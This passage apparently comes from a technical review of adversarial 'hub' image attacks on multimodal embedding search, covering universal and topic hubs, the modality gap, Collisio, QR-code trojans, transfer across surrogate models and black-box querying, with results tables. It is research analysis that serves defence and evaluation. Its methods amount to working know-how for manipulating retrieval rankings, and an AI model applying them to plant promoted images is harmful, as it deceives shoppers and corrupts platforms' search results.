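Experiments support this estimate. Zhang and colleagues made hubs from caption samples of different sizes and found that the share of queries for which the hub ranked first levelled off at around 85% with 100 captions. A small sample is therefore enough for the attack, provided that it comes from the same kind of queries that real users type. Hubs made with queries from another source are weaker.

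Larger changes to the pixels also brought less and less. The table shows the results on ImageBind.

| Perturbation budget | Hub comes first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8% | 96.4% |
| 16/255 | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| 32/255 | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| 64/255 | 91.5% | 99.5% |

At 64/255, a pixel can change by a quarter of its full range, which would be easy to see in many photos, yet the top-1 rate is only 6.4 points higher than at 16/255. This is probably because once the hub's vector points almost exactly toward the centroid, larger pixel changes can bring it little closer. For a seller who only needs a place on the first page, 8/255 could be enough.

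The team also tried other definitions of the centre. Averaging the captions after removing outliers gave a top-1 rate of 84.0%. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the captions, gave 85.3%. Both are close to the centroid's 85.1%.

The medoid, the caption in the sample closest to the others, did far worse, at 11.8%. It may be the most typical caption, but it still describes one particular scene, and an image that copies its vector copies those particulars too. A random caption has an average similarity of 0.219 to the others, less than half the 0.454 at the centre. No single caption lies near the centre, though the medoid scores somewhat higher than a random caption because it is the best of 100.

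### The gap between text and image vectors

A hub can reach an average similarity of at most 0.454, but it outranks the correct photos because they score even lower, averaging 0.311 in ImageBind. The finished hubs averaged 0.392 with the captions, so on average a caption was closer to the hub than to the photo it described.

Correct photos score so low partly because CLIP and related models place image vectors and text vectors in separate clusters, even though they train on matching pairs. Researchers call the distance between the clusters the modality gap. In ImageBind, a random image has an average similarity of 0.292 to other images but only 0.014 to texts. These figures put the centres of the two clusters about 87° apart, almost a right angle.

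An ordinary photo's vector has a large component that it shares with all other photos and that doesn't help match it to captions, so its score depends on what it shows. The attack turns the vector away from the other images and towards the direction that all captions share, which raises its score for every caption. In ImageBind, an average photo's vector is about 88° from the centre of the captions. The attacked photo's vector is only about 30° away, although the photo looks much the same to a person.

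The top-1 rates show that the hub usually comes first. Average similarities alone can't show this, because the hub has to outscore all 5,000 photos, and for many captions some other photo scores higher than the right one.

The same weakness exists when an image is the query and the system ranks texts. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, found a single "hub text" that scored as high as human-written captions, or higher, for many images. An attacker can change a text only word by word, which is much coarser than adjusting pixel values. The fact that a hub text still exists suggests that the problem lies in the arrangement of the vectors as well as in how easy images are to manipulate.

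If the gap helps the attacker, an operator might try to close it by moving the two clusters together. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* that this can itself create hubs. They used CLIP as a classifier, which compares a photo with the name of each possible class and picks the closest. They moved all image vectors towards the texts and all text vectors towards the images by the same amount, then measured accuracy on ten collections. A small shift often improved accuracy, but a larger one lowered it and concentrated the answers on a few class names.

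This happens because the shift adds more to the scores of names that already pointed away from the images. When the shift made the two centres coincide, Sato and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.74 between this increase and the number of photos assigned to a name. CLIP variants trained to reduce the gap mostly kept their accuracy. These tests involved nothing planted, and the hubs were class names rather than images, but they show that a smaller average gap doesn't by itself make a system resistant to hubs.

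### Why does image-to-image search resist better?

Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack on a search that takes photos as queries. The gallery held 200 bird photos, one for each species in the CUB collection, and 5,724 other bird photos served as queries.

| Model | Hub comes first | Hub in top five | Hub in top ten | Median place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 5.5% | 62.2% | 87.7% | 4.2 |
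| OpenCLIP, transformer | 4.1% | 61.0% | 90.7% | 4.7 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 20.0% | 59.4% | 77.7% | 4.1 |
| AudioCLIP | 13.3% | 44.8% | 66.7% | 6.8 |

The hub usually ranks near the top but seldom first, even though this gallery is 25 times smaller than the one in the caption test. On OpenCLIP's transformer, the hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. The right species ranked first for 56.6% of queries, compared with 59.5% before the attack.

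Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is that images and texts form separate clusters. When both the query and the gallery are images, they lie in the same cluster, and a good match scores much higher than a photo does with its caption. The hub therefore needs a higher score to outrank the good matches.

ImageBind's images have an average similarity of 0.292 to one another, so by the centroid formula their centroid is about √0.292 = 0.54 long. A hub that points in the centroid's direction has an average similarity of 0.54 to a varied set of photo queries, compared with 0.292 for an ordinary photo. That should put the hub ahead of most of the gallery, but another photo of the object in the query can plausibly score far more than 0.54 and would then rank above it. In a collection that contains only birds, all the similarities would be higher, but the order should be the same. This fits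 a hub that often ranks fourth or fifth and rarely first.

The top-10 rate of 90.7% was measured in a gallery of only about 200 images. The hub's median place of 4.7 is roughly 2.3% of the way down the results. If the same share of images stayed ahead of it in a larger gallery, it would place around 118th among 5,000 photos. It would make the fifty results that JD SnapShop returns only if the gallery held no more than about 2,100 images. This estimate is rough, since a real shop sells more than birds and a varied gallery might have fewer close matches for each query. Still, it suggests that a universal hub would rarely appear in a photo search over millions of products.

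The same geometry helps explain why ten random image queries were already difficult for CA+. Suppose the queries are unrelated, with an average similarity to one another of zero. The centroid of n such queries has length 1/√n, so the highest average similarity a candidate can reach is 1 for one query, 0.71 for two, 0.45 for five and 0.32 for ten. In a caption search, the right photo would score about 0.32 too, but in a search for products by photo, other pictures of the same product should score far higher.

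This calculation applies to vectors of length one, which Zhou and colleagues used in 2021 but not in all of their 2020 tests. It also can't explain the whole difference between CA+ and the hubs, since the CA+ experiments used far fewer rounds and smaller models. The bird test is better evidence that photo queries are harder to capture, because it used the same models, budget and number of rounds as the caption test. But the two tests also differed in the subject of the photos and the size of the gallery.

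The ceiling for unrelated queries falls as their number grows and would be close to zero for 25,000. Captions share a direction, which keeps their ceiling near 0.45 however many there are. Photo queries can also share a direction if the set is narrow enough. Ten photos with an average similarity of 0.8 to one another have a centroid of length 0.91, so searches for armchairs alone are a much better target for a seller than searches by every shopper.

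## What if the attacker knows the subject of the queries but not their wording?

A seller who wants to reach people looking for armchairs can guess the subject of their searches but not the words they will type. One shopper writes "green armchair" and another "olive velvet reading chair", and an image made for the first search may not rise for the second. When the attacker has the embedding model, the exact wording matters little on CLIP but a great deal on BLIP-2, a more accurate model for matching images and texts. On BLIP-2, automatically rewording a known query recovers only a small part of the attack's lost effectiveness.

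### One query in other words

*Poison once, fool many* (Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues, 2025) describes Collisio, an attack for somebody who knows one wording of a query. In the paper's example, an attacker wants a misleading picture to appear in searches about climate change. He makes it for the query "Film about rising global temperatures", but a user may type "Climate change documentary on environmental impact".

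The researchers first measured how much less effective the attack is when the attacker makes no allowance for differences in wording. They used two galleries: the 1,000 test photos of Flickr30k, a collection of captioned everyday photos, and the 5,000 of MS COCO. Each photo had at least five captions written by people. In each of 500 trials, the researchers took one caption as the attacker's target query, altered an unrelated photo to match it and added the result to the gallery. Then they searched with the other captions of the target caption's original photo, which had not been used in the attack.

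With a perturbation budget of 4/255 on Flickr30k and a CLIP model with a vision transformer, the planted image came first in every search that used the exact target query and in 89.2% of searches that used the other captions. On BLIP-2 the rate fell from 85.2% to 31.0%, and on MS COCO it fell from 67.2% to 19.9%.

The loss on CLIP is probably small because of the gap between text and image vectors. If the attack worked perfectly, the planted image's vector would point the same way as the target query's. Its similarity to any other query would then equal the similarity between the two queries, so it would outrank the right photo whenever the other query is closer to the target query than to its own photo. In models of this kind, captions have low similarity to their own photos, so two descriptions of the same scene should usually be closer to each other than to the photo.

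A planted image is harder to push to the top with BLIP-2, which ranks the right photo first for 85.1% of Flickr30k captions, compared with 61.2% for the CLIP transformer. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 aligns images and texts more tightly, so a small change in the caption lowers the planted image's rank more.

The attack looks stronger if the planted image only has to rank in the top five. With BLIP-2, it did so for 80.7% of the other captions on Flickr30k and 48.0% on MS COCO. A shop that shows fifty products per page would therefore often display the image however the shopper worded the query, at least in galleries this small.

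### How Collisio covers the other wordings

Collisio starts by turning the target query into many variants, and Lazzaro and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

The simplest way to vary a query's wording is to swap in synonyms. The language model BERT ranks the query's words by how much they matter to its meaning. The method replaces the top three, using three synonyms for each, which gives up to 27 variants. The synonyms come from thesauruses because a model that fills in blanks can change the meaning, for example by replacing "pizza" with "pasta" in "I like pizza".

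Another way is to have a large language model write 15 rewordings of the whole query. Lazzaro and colleagues used a version of Mistral Small.

The last way requires a search on the attacked system. The attacker enters the target query, takes the first result or the first five, and uses a model that can read images to write 15 captions for each. Lazzaro and colleagues count being able to search the system as an extra capability, but on a shop's website the attacker only needs the search box.

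Some of the variants drift away from the original meaning, so the attacker embeds them all and keeps the n that lie closest to the target query. The target query itself always stays in the set. Finally, PGD alters the photo to raise the sum of its similarities to every query q in the set, where v is the photo's vector and u(q) the query's:

maximise Σ cos(v, u(q)), for all q in the set

This sum is largest when v points toward the centroid of the set, so the last step works like the hub attack but uses a few closely related queries instead of 100 random ones. Making one image took about 2.4 seconds for the CLIP transformer and 34 seconds for BLIP-2.

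PGD ran for 100 steps, each one hundredth of the budget. As with CA+, a longer run might have done better, especially on BLIP-2, where the attack often failed even with the exact query. Doubling the budget to 8/255 raised BLIP-2's top-1 rate on Flickr30k from 85.2% to 99.0% for the exact query, and from 31.0% to 49.0% for the other captions.

### How much do the variants recover?

The table gives top-1 rates on Flickr30k with a budget of 4/255. Every row after the first uses captions the attacker has not seen. In the last four rows, the attacker adds the five variants closest to the target query.

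| What the attacker aims at | CLIP, transformer | CLIP, ResNet-101 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact query the user types | 100.0% | 99.8% | 85.2% |
| The target query alone | 89.2% | 89.4% | 31.0% |
| With synonym variants | 89.0% | 90.7% | 31.4% |
| With rewordings by a language model | 90.0% | 91.5% | 32.3% |
| With captions of the first result | 90.6% | 94.6% | 35.9% |
| With captions of the first five results | 92.9% | 94.9% | 34.2% |

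Synonyms hardly help, and rewordings by a language model add only one or two points. This may be because the choice of details matters more than the choice of words. Two people describing the same photo may mention different things, such as the skateboard or the wall behind it, but rewording a sentence doesn't change which things it describes. Captions of retrieved photos can supply some of the missing details.

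The test also favours those captions, because every test query describes one particular photo in the gallery. The attacker's search often returns that photo, so he collects captions of the same picture the users are describing. Shoppers who want an armchair don't all have one stored photo in mind, so captions would probably help less with their searches.

In Lazzaro and colleagues' BLIP-2 results, adding variants sometimes did worse than using the target query alone, although they write that it always does better. Adding one caption of the first result raised the top-1 rate on Flickr30k from 31.0% to 38.6%, the highest rate any variant reached there at this budget, but adding 15 captions lowered it to 24.3%. The target query is half of the set with one caption and one sixteenth with 15, so the larger set may pull the image towards the captioning model's style and away from what people write.

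Careless selection does more harm when the captions come from five photos. At most one of these is the photo that the users describe, so at least four captions in five are about another picture. On BLIP-2, adding five of these captions at random gave a top-1 rate of 8.5%, compared with 34.2% for the five closest to the target query. Random selection made almost no difference with a language model's rewordings, which stay close to the original anyway.

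An image made for one query can also rise in the results for unrelated ones. Lazzaro and colleagues used the larger budget and 15 rewordings, then searched with captions of other photos. On the CLIP transformer, the right photo came first for 58.3% of Flickr30k captions, down from 61.1%, so the planted image took its place in almost 3% of these searches. On BLIP-2, which is harder to attack, the drop was only 0.1 points.

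All these figures are for systems without protection, and both JPEG compression and encoders trained to resist altered images weaken Collisio considerably.

### When the system uses another scoring rule

BLIP-2 can also rank images by processing each one together with the text and outputting a learned score for how well they match. This is more accurate than comparing separate image and text vectors, and puts the right photo first for 90.0% of Flickr30k captions. Lazzaro and colleagues tested what happens when the system ranks by this score but the attacker has made his image using cosine similarity.

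| Gallery and query | Planted image first | Planted image in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, exact query | 38.4% | 93.6% |
| Flickr30k, other captions | 4.7% | 71.8% |
| MS COCO, exact query | 26.4% | 62.2% |
| MS COCO, other captions | 2.2% | 37.4% |

These results are for a budget of 4/255. On Flickr30k, the planted image rarely ranks first but is usually close behind the top result. Adding variants didn't change this. The best of them brought the top-1 rate to 4.8% and the top-5 rate to 76.2%.

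An attacker who knew about the match score could target it directly, since it comes from a neural network and has a gradient too. The table therefore shows how much less effective the attack is when the attacker guesses the scoring rule wrong, but not how well the match score would resist an attack designed for it.

### One keyword

An attacker may not know any complete query, only a word that he expects many queries to contain. Hu, Chen and Li (2022), in *Towards Making a Trojan-Horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval*, built an attack for this case and hid it in a QR code. They collected twenty advertising images from the internet and pasted the same code into the top right corner of each, at about a tenth of the image's size. They then used PGD-like steps to change only the pixels of the code.

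The loss penalizes pixels more the further they move from the original QR code, but no perturbation budget caps the change. With a strong enough penalty, a phone can still scan the code. Anyone can see the code, but people expect one on an advertisement and have little reason to study its squares.

To get a vector for a word such as "cow", Hu and colleagues averaged the vectors of up to 500 captions that contain it, which gives a centroid for that word. They argue that a word's meaning depends on the sentence around it, so they didn't embed the word alone. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues used centroids to build universal hubs.

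The experiment used 24 words: eight nouns, eight verbs and eight adjectives, including "motorcycle", "swimming" and "maroon". Each centroid was computed from captions in the training part of a collection, and the test queries came from another part, so the attack was built without access to those queries. The model was CLIP ViT-B/32, either in its original form or fine-tuned on the same collection. The table shows how often at least one advertisement reached the top ten.

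| Gallery | Model | Plain advertisements | With altered codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | Original CLIP | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Flickr30k | Fine-tuned CLIP | 0.8% | 77.1% |
| MS COCO | Original CLIP | 0.0% | 82.3% |
| MS COCO | Fine-tuned CLIP | 1.8% | 44.9% |

The attack also works when the word plays a minor part in the query. The researchers' examples for "cow" include a caption about a child in a helmet and a cow vest.

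The attack counts as a success if any one of several advertisements gets through, so a seller with a single product photo should expect a lower rate. Planting several images can also crowd out the other results. On the original CLIP, the right photo was in the top ten for 94.9% of Flickr30k queries before the attack and 52.1% after it. Lazzaro and colleagues saw a similar effect when they planted up to ten images for one target query.

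The fine-tuned models in the table are closer to the ones that Wayfair and Mercari run. Hu and colleagues think fine-tuning helps because a better model fills the top places with relevant images. If they mean only the right photo, this can't be the whole explanation, because that photo fills just one of the top ten places. Fine-tuning may also raise the scores of other photos that partly fit the caption, but the experiment doesn't test this.

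### One topic

People can search for the same subject without using any of the same words, as with "mountain climbing" and "camping under the stars". Zhang and colleagues therefore made hubs for groups of captions with similar vectors as well as for single words, using ImageBind and the 25,000 MS COCO captions. For the word hubs, they had ChatGPT pick 100 distinctive visual words and took the centroid of all captions containing each one. For the topic hubs, they used the k-means algorithm to sort the captions into 1,000 clusters of about 25 and took the centroid of each cluster.

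| Hub | Queries | Hub comes first | Hub in top ten | Median place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | Containing the word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 51 |
| One word | Unrelated | 0.2% | 0.7% | 912 |
| One cluster | In the cluster | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| One cluster | Unrelated | 8.6% | 18.4% | 24 |

The perfect score shows only that each cluster's hub came first for every search the attacker already knew about. Zhang and colleagues built each hub from all the captions in its cluster and describe no separate test set, so they scored it on the same queries they had used to make it.

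The overlap itself probably inflates the result only a little. Suppose the 25 captions in a cluster have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. A vector at their centroid has an average similarity of 0.72 to those captions and 0.69 to new ones from the same cluster. The way k-means forms the clusters helps the attack more. It groups captions that lie close to a common centre in the victim model's space, and the attack then aims at that centre. A real shopper's search about the same subject might fall in a different cluster.

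The cluster hubs also appear in many unrelated searches. They rank first in 8.6% of them, which is about 2,150 captions, or some 86 for each caption in the cluster. With a median place of 24, the hub would appear on a page of fifty results in a large share of searches on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues call this a modest trade-off. The extra views would be unwelcome to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, though a seller might like them.

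The word hubs, by contrast, did worse than expected, and the result is hard to explain. On the same model, a universal hub came first for 85.1% of all captions. A hub made for captions with one particular word should do at least as well on those captions, because it is built to match their centroid, yet it came first for only 28.6% of them. High average similarity doesn't guarantee a high rank, and the chosen words may have been difficult, but the paper doesn't account for the difference. In a later test, word hubs made from other people's captions did much better.

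### Captions from somewhere else

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs using proxy queries from three other caption collections: MSR-VTT, which describes short videos; AudioCaps, which describes sound recordings; and CUB-200, which describes birds. They tested these hubs on MS COCO, again with its photos as the gallery. The table shows how often each kind of hub came first, with the earlier results for MS COCO's own captions at the top.

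| Source of captions | Universal hub | Word hub | Cluster hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO itself | 85.1% | 28.6% | 100% |
| MSR-VTT | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| AudioCaps | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200 | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

The universal hubs do worse the further their source captions are from descriptions of everyday scenes. Video captions mention much the same people, objects and places as photo captions, but captions of recordings describe what a listener hears, and bird captions describe beaks and feathers. Part of each collection's centroid therefore reflects its subject, and a larger sample doesn't remove that part because the added captions are about the same subject.

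Even a moderate mismatch between the attacker's proxy collection and the real queries weakens the attack considerably. A universal hub made from MS COCO's own captions already stops about 30° short of their centroid. If the proxy collection's centroid is also 30° from the real one, in an unrelated direction, the hub's average similarity to the queries falls from 0.392 to about 0.34. That is not far above the correct photos' 0.311, and the hub loses first place in many searches where the scores are close.

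The weaker hubs can still be useful to a seller. The hub made from bird captions ranked first twelve times as often as ImageBind's strongest natural hub, and the one made from video captions reached the top ten for 76.8% of queries.

Choosing a subject removes much of the mismatch, because bird captions are a good guide to searches about birds even if they are a poor guide to searches in general. The cluster hubs take advantage of this. Zhang and colleagues pooled the proxy captions with the MS COCO captions, which served as the users' queries, and divided the collection into 300 clusters. They built each hub from the proxy captions in a cluster and tested it on the MS COCO captions in the same cluster. This is a fairer test than the earlier one because they didn't build the hubs from the users' queries, but they still helped the attacker by using those queries to form the clusters.

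The procedure also leaves out every subject that the two collections don't share, because a cluster needs captions from both. The 71.6% for bird captions has a standard deviation of zero, which suggests that it comes from a single cluster. The last column therefore doesn't show the success rate for just any topic a seller might choose.

The word hubs come closest to the seller's situation. He picks a word, gathers public captions that contain it and aims the image at their centroid, without seeing any real queries. Hubs made from video captions ranked first for an average of 67.1% of the MS COCO captions containing the same word, and in the top ten for 85.7%. The top-1 rate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so success depends heavily on the word.

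These figures are also more than twice the 28.6% for hubs made from the MS COCO captions themselves. Proxy captions can't represent users' queries better than the queries themselves do, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the words used. The later test used words that appear in both collections, and these may be more common and easier to target than the words ChatGPT selected. It is therefore doubtful that the 28.6% figure shows how much an attacker can do with one word.

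Hu and colleagues' results with QR codes support the higher estimate. When the captions behind the codes came from MS COCO and the searches from Flickr30k, at least one advertisement reached the top ten for 83.1% of queries on the original CLIP, down from 97.2%, and for 58.6% on the fine-tuned model, down from 77.1%. When the collections were swapped, the rate fell less, from 82.3% to 77.8% on the original CLIP and from 44.9% to 44.5% on the fine-tuned model. But both collections describe everyday photos in full sentences, which makes them unusually good substitutes for each other. Shoppers may type phrases like "armchair green cheap", which are very different from captions, and none of these experiments used real shop searches.

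## Does the promotion survive a different embedding model?

In the attacks so far, the seller had access to the shop's own embedding model. A seller without it can use surrogate models to alter his photo and hope that the altered photo also rises in the shop's results. In tests with captions as queries, such photos ranked first in about three quarters of searches when the target model shared its image encoder with one of the surrogates. On less closely related models, they still ranked far higher than they would have unaltered, but rarely high enough for a user to see them.

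### What has to carry over

The promotion survives only if the pixel changes that moved the photo's vector towards the query vectors in the surrogate model also do so in the victim model. The two models have unrelated coordinates, so the vector the seller aimed for on the surrogate has no meaning in the victim model's space. The victim model computes its own vectors for the altered photo, the queries and the other candidates.

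The altered image may move closer to the query on the shop's model and still not reach the top results. Suppose the mug's similarity to the armchair query rises from 0.18 to 0.88 on the surrogate, but only from 0.18 to 0.50 on the shop's model. The two armchairs score 0.84 and 0.77 and the sofa 0.61, so the mug stays in fourth place. In a gallery of millions, the mug would overtake many unrelated products, such as lamps and toasters, but would still rank too low for shoppers to see it.

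The ImageBind figures show how far an image's vector must turn toward the centroid of the captions to become a hub. The centroid has a length of 0.454, so a photo whose vector is at an angle θ to it has an average similarity to the captions of 0.454 × cos θ.

| Angle from the centroid | Average similarity to the captions |
|---|---|
| 88° (ordinary photo) | 0.02 |
| 60° | 0.23 |
| 47° | 0.31 (same as the correct photos) |
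| 30° (white-box hub) | 0.39 |

A transferred hub that moved from 88° to 60° would cover almost half the distance a white-box hub covers. It would score far above a random photo but, on average, below the photos that belong to the captions.

### Transfer between digit models

In 2020, Zhou and colleagues tested whether CA+ transfers between networks, using the handwritten digits. Besides their small three-layer network, they trained LeNet, which has less capacity, and ResNet-18, which has more. They made each adversarial candidate on one network for a single query, then measured its rank for that query on the other two. The table gives the average normalised rank, with the place in the gallery of 10,000 in brackets.

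| Image made on | Ranked by LeNet | Ranked by the small network | Ranked by ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 16.6% (1,660) | 35.1% (3,510) | 34.3% (3,430) |
| Small network | 28.6% (2,860) | 2.1% (210) | 31.3% (3,130) |
| ResNet-18 | 24.4% (2,440) | 27.0% (2,700) | 2.2% (220) |

An unaltered candidate would rank at 50% on average, or place 5,000. On a different network, the altered images kept between 39% and 54% of the gain they had made on the network they were designed for. Even the best average was place 2,440. The gallery holds about 1,000 pictures of each digit, so an image ranked among those of the query's digit would be in roughly the first 1,000.

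As before, the averages may hide some successes, and the paper gives no top-k rates.

ResNet-18 was the best surrogate and LeNet the worst. Zhou and colleagues conclude that networks with more capacity are harder to attack, but the table supports this only for transferred images. In the white-box tests, ResNet-18 resisted attack no better than the small network, and LeNet resisted best.

They found similar transfer between copies of the small network with the same architecture but different weights. Knowing that a shop runs a ResNet-18 would therefore help a seller much less than having the actual weights.

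These tests were fairly generous to the attacker, who had only one known query to target. The white-box result for the small network also matches the earlier result at ε = 0.3, which suggests that the tests used the largest budget. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues left transfer attacks out of their robustness score because they considered transferable perturbations much harder to find than white-box ones. They list one attack from person search, AdvPattern (2019), which has an "impersonation" mode that promotes a chosen candidate. But their own experiments cover digits, clothes, birds, cars and eBay products, so they give no transfer rate for promotion in face or person search.

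### Three surrogates against a fourth model

An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can work on several surrogates at once, called an ensemble. A pixel change that helps on all of them is more likely to exploit something that the victim shares. Zhang and colleagues applied this to their hubs. They embedded the same 100 captions with each of three surrogates, which gives three centroids m₁, m₂ and m₃, and ran PGD on the average loss:

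L = −( cos(v₁, m₁) + cos(v₂, m₂) + cos(v₃, m₃) ) / 3

Here v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the surrogates' vectors for the altered photo. Each of the team's four models served in turn as the victim, with the other three as surrogates. The gallery was again the 5,000 MS COCO photos, and the queries were the 25,000 captions.

| Victim | Hub first, white-box | Hub first, transfer | Hub in top ten, transfer | Median place, transfer |
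|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 98.2% | 1 |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 597 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 764 |

By chance, an image would rank first for 0.02% of captions and have a median rank of 2,500. The hubs on AudioCLIP and ResNet-50 did better than chance on both measures, so some of the promotion transferred. But 0.2% of the captions is only about 50 searches, fewer than the 102 that ImageBind's strongest natural hub gets without any attack.

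The two successes are doubtful tests of transfer, because ImageBind was built on OpenCLIP's transformer and keeps its visual encoder. When either model is the victim, the other is among the surrogates. Their search results before the attack are almost identical, with the right photo first for 48.4% and 48.5% of captions.

The attacker in these two tests therefore had more or less the victim's own encoder, plus two models that didn't help. Those two models may explain why the top-1 rate fell about eight points from the white-box result, since the same small pixel changes had to work on all three.

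The same doubt applies to hubs for a single word or topic. When Zhang and colleagues made these hubs on ImageBind and tested them on OpenCLIP, the word hubs came first for 26.1% of their target queries, compared with 28.6% on ImageBind. The topic hubs again came first for 100%. The hubs transferred much less well between other pairs of models.

Zhang and colleagues reply that real systems use a small pool of encoders, so an attacker can guess the right family and include a related model in the ensemble. This is a good argument for a shop that runs a public model unchanged, because the attack is then effectively white-box. It applies less well to Wayfair and Mercari, which fine-tuned their models.

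### How close do the models have to be?

*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by part of the same team, tested each surrogate alone. The researchers altered 100 ImageNet photos, each to match a randomly chosen label, with a budget of 16/255. They then used the victim as a classifier and counted how often it picked that label.

| Image made on | ImageBind | OpenCLIP, transformer | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 |
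|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |

The models fall into two families, one based on a CLIP transformer, which includes ImageBind, and one based on CLIP's ResNet-50, which includes AudioCLIP. The altered images transferred almost perfectly within a family and hardly at all outside it. Images made using both OpenCLIP models together worked against ImageBind every time and AudioCLIP 90% of the time, but each target was still in the same family as one of the OpenCLIP models.

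The AudioCLIP in this table is a partly trained version, still close to the original CLIP. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also tried the finished version, whose image, text and sound encoders had been further trained together, and the adversarial images did not transfer to it. Fine-tuning a public model can therefore stop images made against the original from working on the new version. This is encouraging for Wayfair and Mercari, though it is only one case, and training a model to handle sound may change it more than tuning it on product photos does.

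The table also seems to contradict the hub results. Labels transferred from ResNet-50 to AudioCLIP 88% of the time, but hubs ranked first on AudioCLIP for only 0.2% of captions. Both tests attacked a partly trained AudioCLIP, and the surrogates for the hubs included ResNet-50.

A likely reason is that a classifier is easier to fool than a search engine. An altered image of a mug fools a classifier if it is closer to the word "eagle" than to any other label, but in a search for "eagle" it is ranked against other images and can still come behind every real photo of an eagle.

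The ensemble may also have weakened the hubs. ImageBind and OpenCLIP's transformer were two of the three surrogates for AudioCLIP, so two thirds of the loss came from essentially one encoder in the wrong family. Zhang and colleagues omitted their single-surrogate results because ensembles did better, so it isn't clear how much this mattered.

### Do more surrogates help?

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used up to 64 CLIP encoders as surrogates to make one perturbation that works on any photo, so a seller could add it to his whole catalogue. The targeted version pulls each photo towards one sentence the attacker has chosen.

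Computing gradients on 64 models at every step would be slow, so the method uses only a few at a time. It favors models it has rarely used and those the perturbation currently fools least. With a pool of 16 encoders, using one per step took 0.3 GPU-days and using all 16 took 8.0. In tests where the aim was only to cause errors, one encoder per step worked about as well as all 16.

To test promotion, the researchers added the perturbation to a random photo in a gallery of 3,900 MS COCO images, searched with the chosen sentence and recorded the photo's rank. They ran this test 50 times for each of ten sentences on each of nine victim models. The perturbation budget was 12/255.

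| Surrogates | Average place | Normalised rank | Success as a classifier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 233 | 6.0% | 75.8% |
| 32 | 206 | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| 64 | 167.5 | 4.3% | 80.4% |

This is a fairer test of transfer than the one with ImageBind because none of the nine victim models was in the pool. Five of them were OpenAI's CLIP models, and the pool contained no OpenAI encoders. The photo rose from an expected rank of about 1,950 to 167.5, so promotion can transfer between separately trained models.

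An average place of 167.5 is still well outside a page of fifty results. If the normalised rank stayed at 4.3% in a gallery the size of Wayfair's, the photo would be around place 8.6 million. Some photos may have ranked much higher than average, but Huang and colleagues report no top-k rates for this test. The last column shows again that success against a classifier is a poor guide to success in search. With 64 surrogates, the victim models assigned the attacker's sentence to 80.4% of the altered images.

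A seller could tailor the changes to a single photo, which should work better than this test's one pattern for all photos. But the test used the exact sentence the attack had aimed at, which a seller would rarely know.

Most other work on transfer doesn't measure promotion. The main results of Huang and colleagues come from perturbations that only make the search less accurate. With 64 surrogates, altering every photo in the gallery cut the share of captions for which the right photo ranked first by 65.8%, but this kind of attack gives no particular seller an advantage. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) notes that transfer attacks on models of this kind mainly push matching images and texts apart.

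Newer methods succeed more often but still depend on the surrogate model. In image-text retrieval on Flickr30k, the method in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) beat its competitors on all 24 black-box measures, but its success still depended on the pair of models.

### The Pinecone demonstration

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an image search application from a developer tutorial by Pinecone, a company that sells vector databases. They did not attack a customer's site. The application uses a proprietary variant of CLIP, which the researchers treated as unknown, so they made their hubs using only OpenCLIP's transformer. The queries and the 200-photo gallery came from the bird photos in the earlier image-to-image test.

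| | Hub first | Hub in top three | Hub in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinecone | 7.5% | 21.4% | 31.7% |
| OpenCLIP, white-box | 4.1% | 34.6% | 61.0% |
| Chance | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The top-5 rate is about thirteen times what chance would give, so the hub transferred. Zhang and colleagues call the result comparable to their white-box tests, but that overstates it somewhat, because the top-5 rate fell by half.

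The hub came first more often than in the white-box test, probably because it faced weaker competition. Before the attack, Pinecone's system ranked the right species first for 25.4% of queries, compared with 59.5% for OpenCLIP. The gap also suggests that the two models differ considerably, which would make this better evidence of transfer than the results on ImageBind. But nobody outside Pinecone can tell how closely its variant is related to OpenCLIP.

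The gallery is tiny, as in the earlier test on these photos, so a seller in a large shop could not expect his product to appear in a third of searches.

### Asking the victim model directly

An attacker doesn't need a surrogate if he can get scores for his trial images from the victim's system. Zhang and colleagues adapted Square Attack, a method that changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change only if the score improves. The score was the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the centroid of the sample queries. They allowed 100,000 trials for each hub.

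| Victim | Hub first | Hub in top ten | Median place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 0.7% | 15.2% | 121 |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 0.7% | 15.7% | 115 |
| AudioCLIP | 4.6% | 22.9% | 61 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 23.4% | 42 |

On AudioCLIP and ResNet-50, where transfer failed, this put the hub in the top ten for more than a fifth of captions. On the other two models, it did far worse than transfer from a closely related model. Results also varied widely between hubs. On ImageBind, the top-10 rate had a standard deviation of 16.1 points, which was larger than the average rate.

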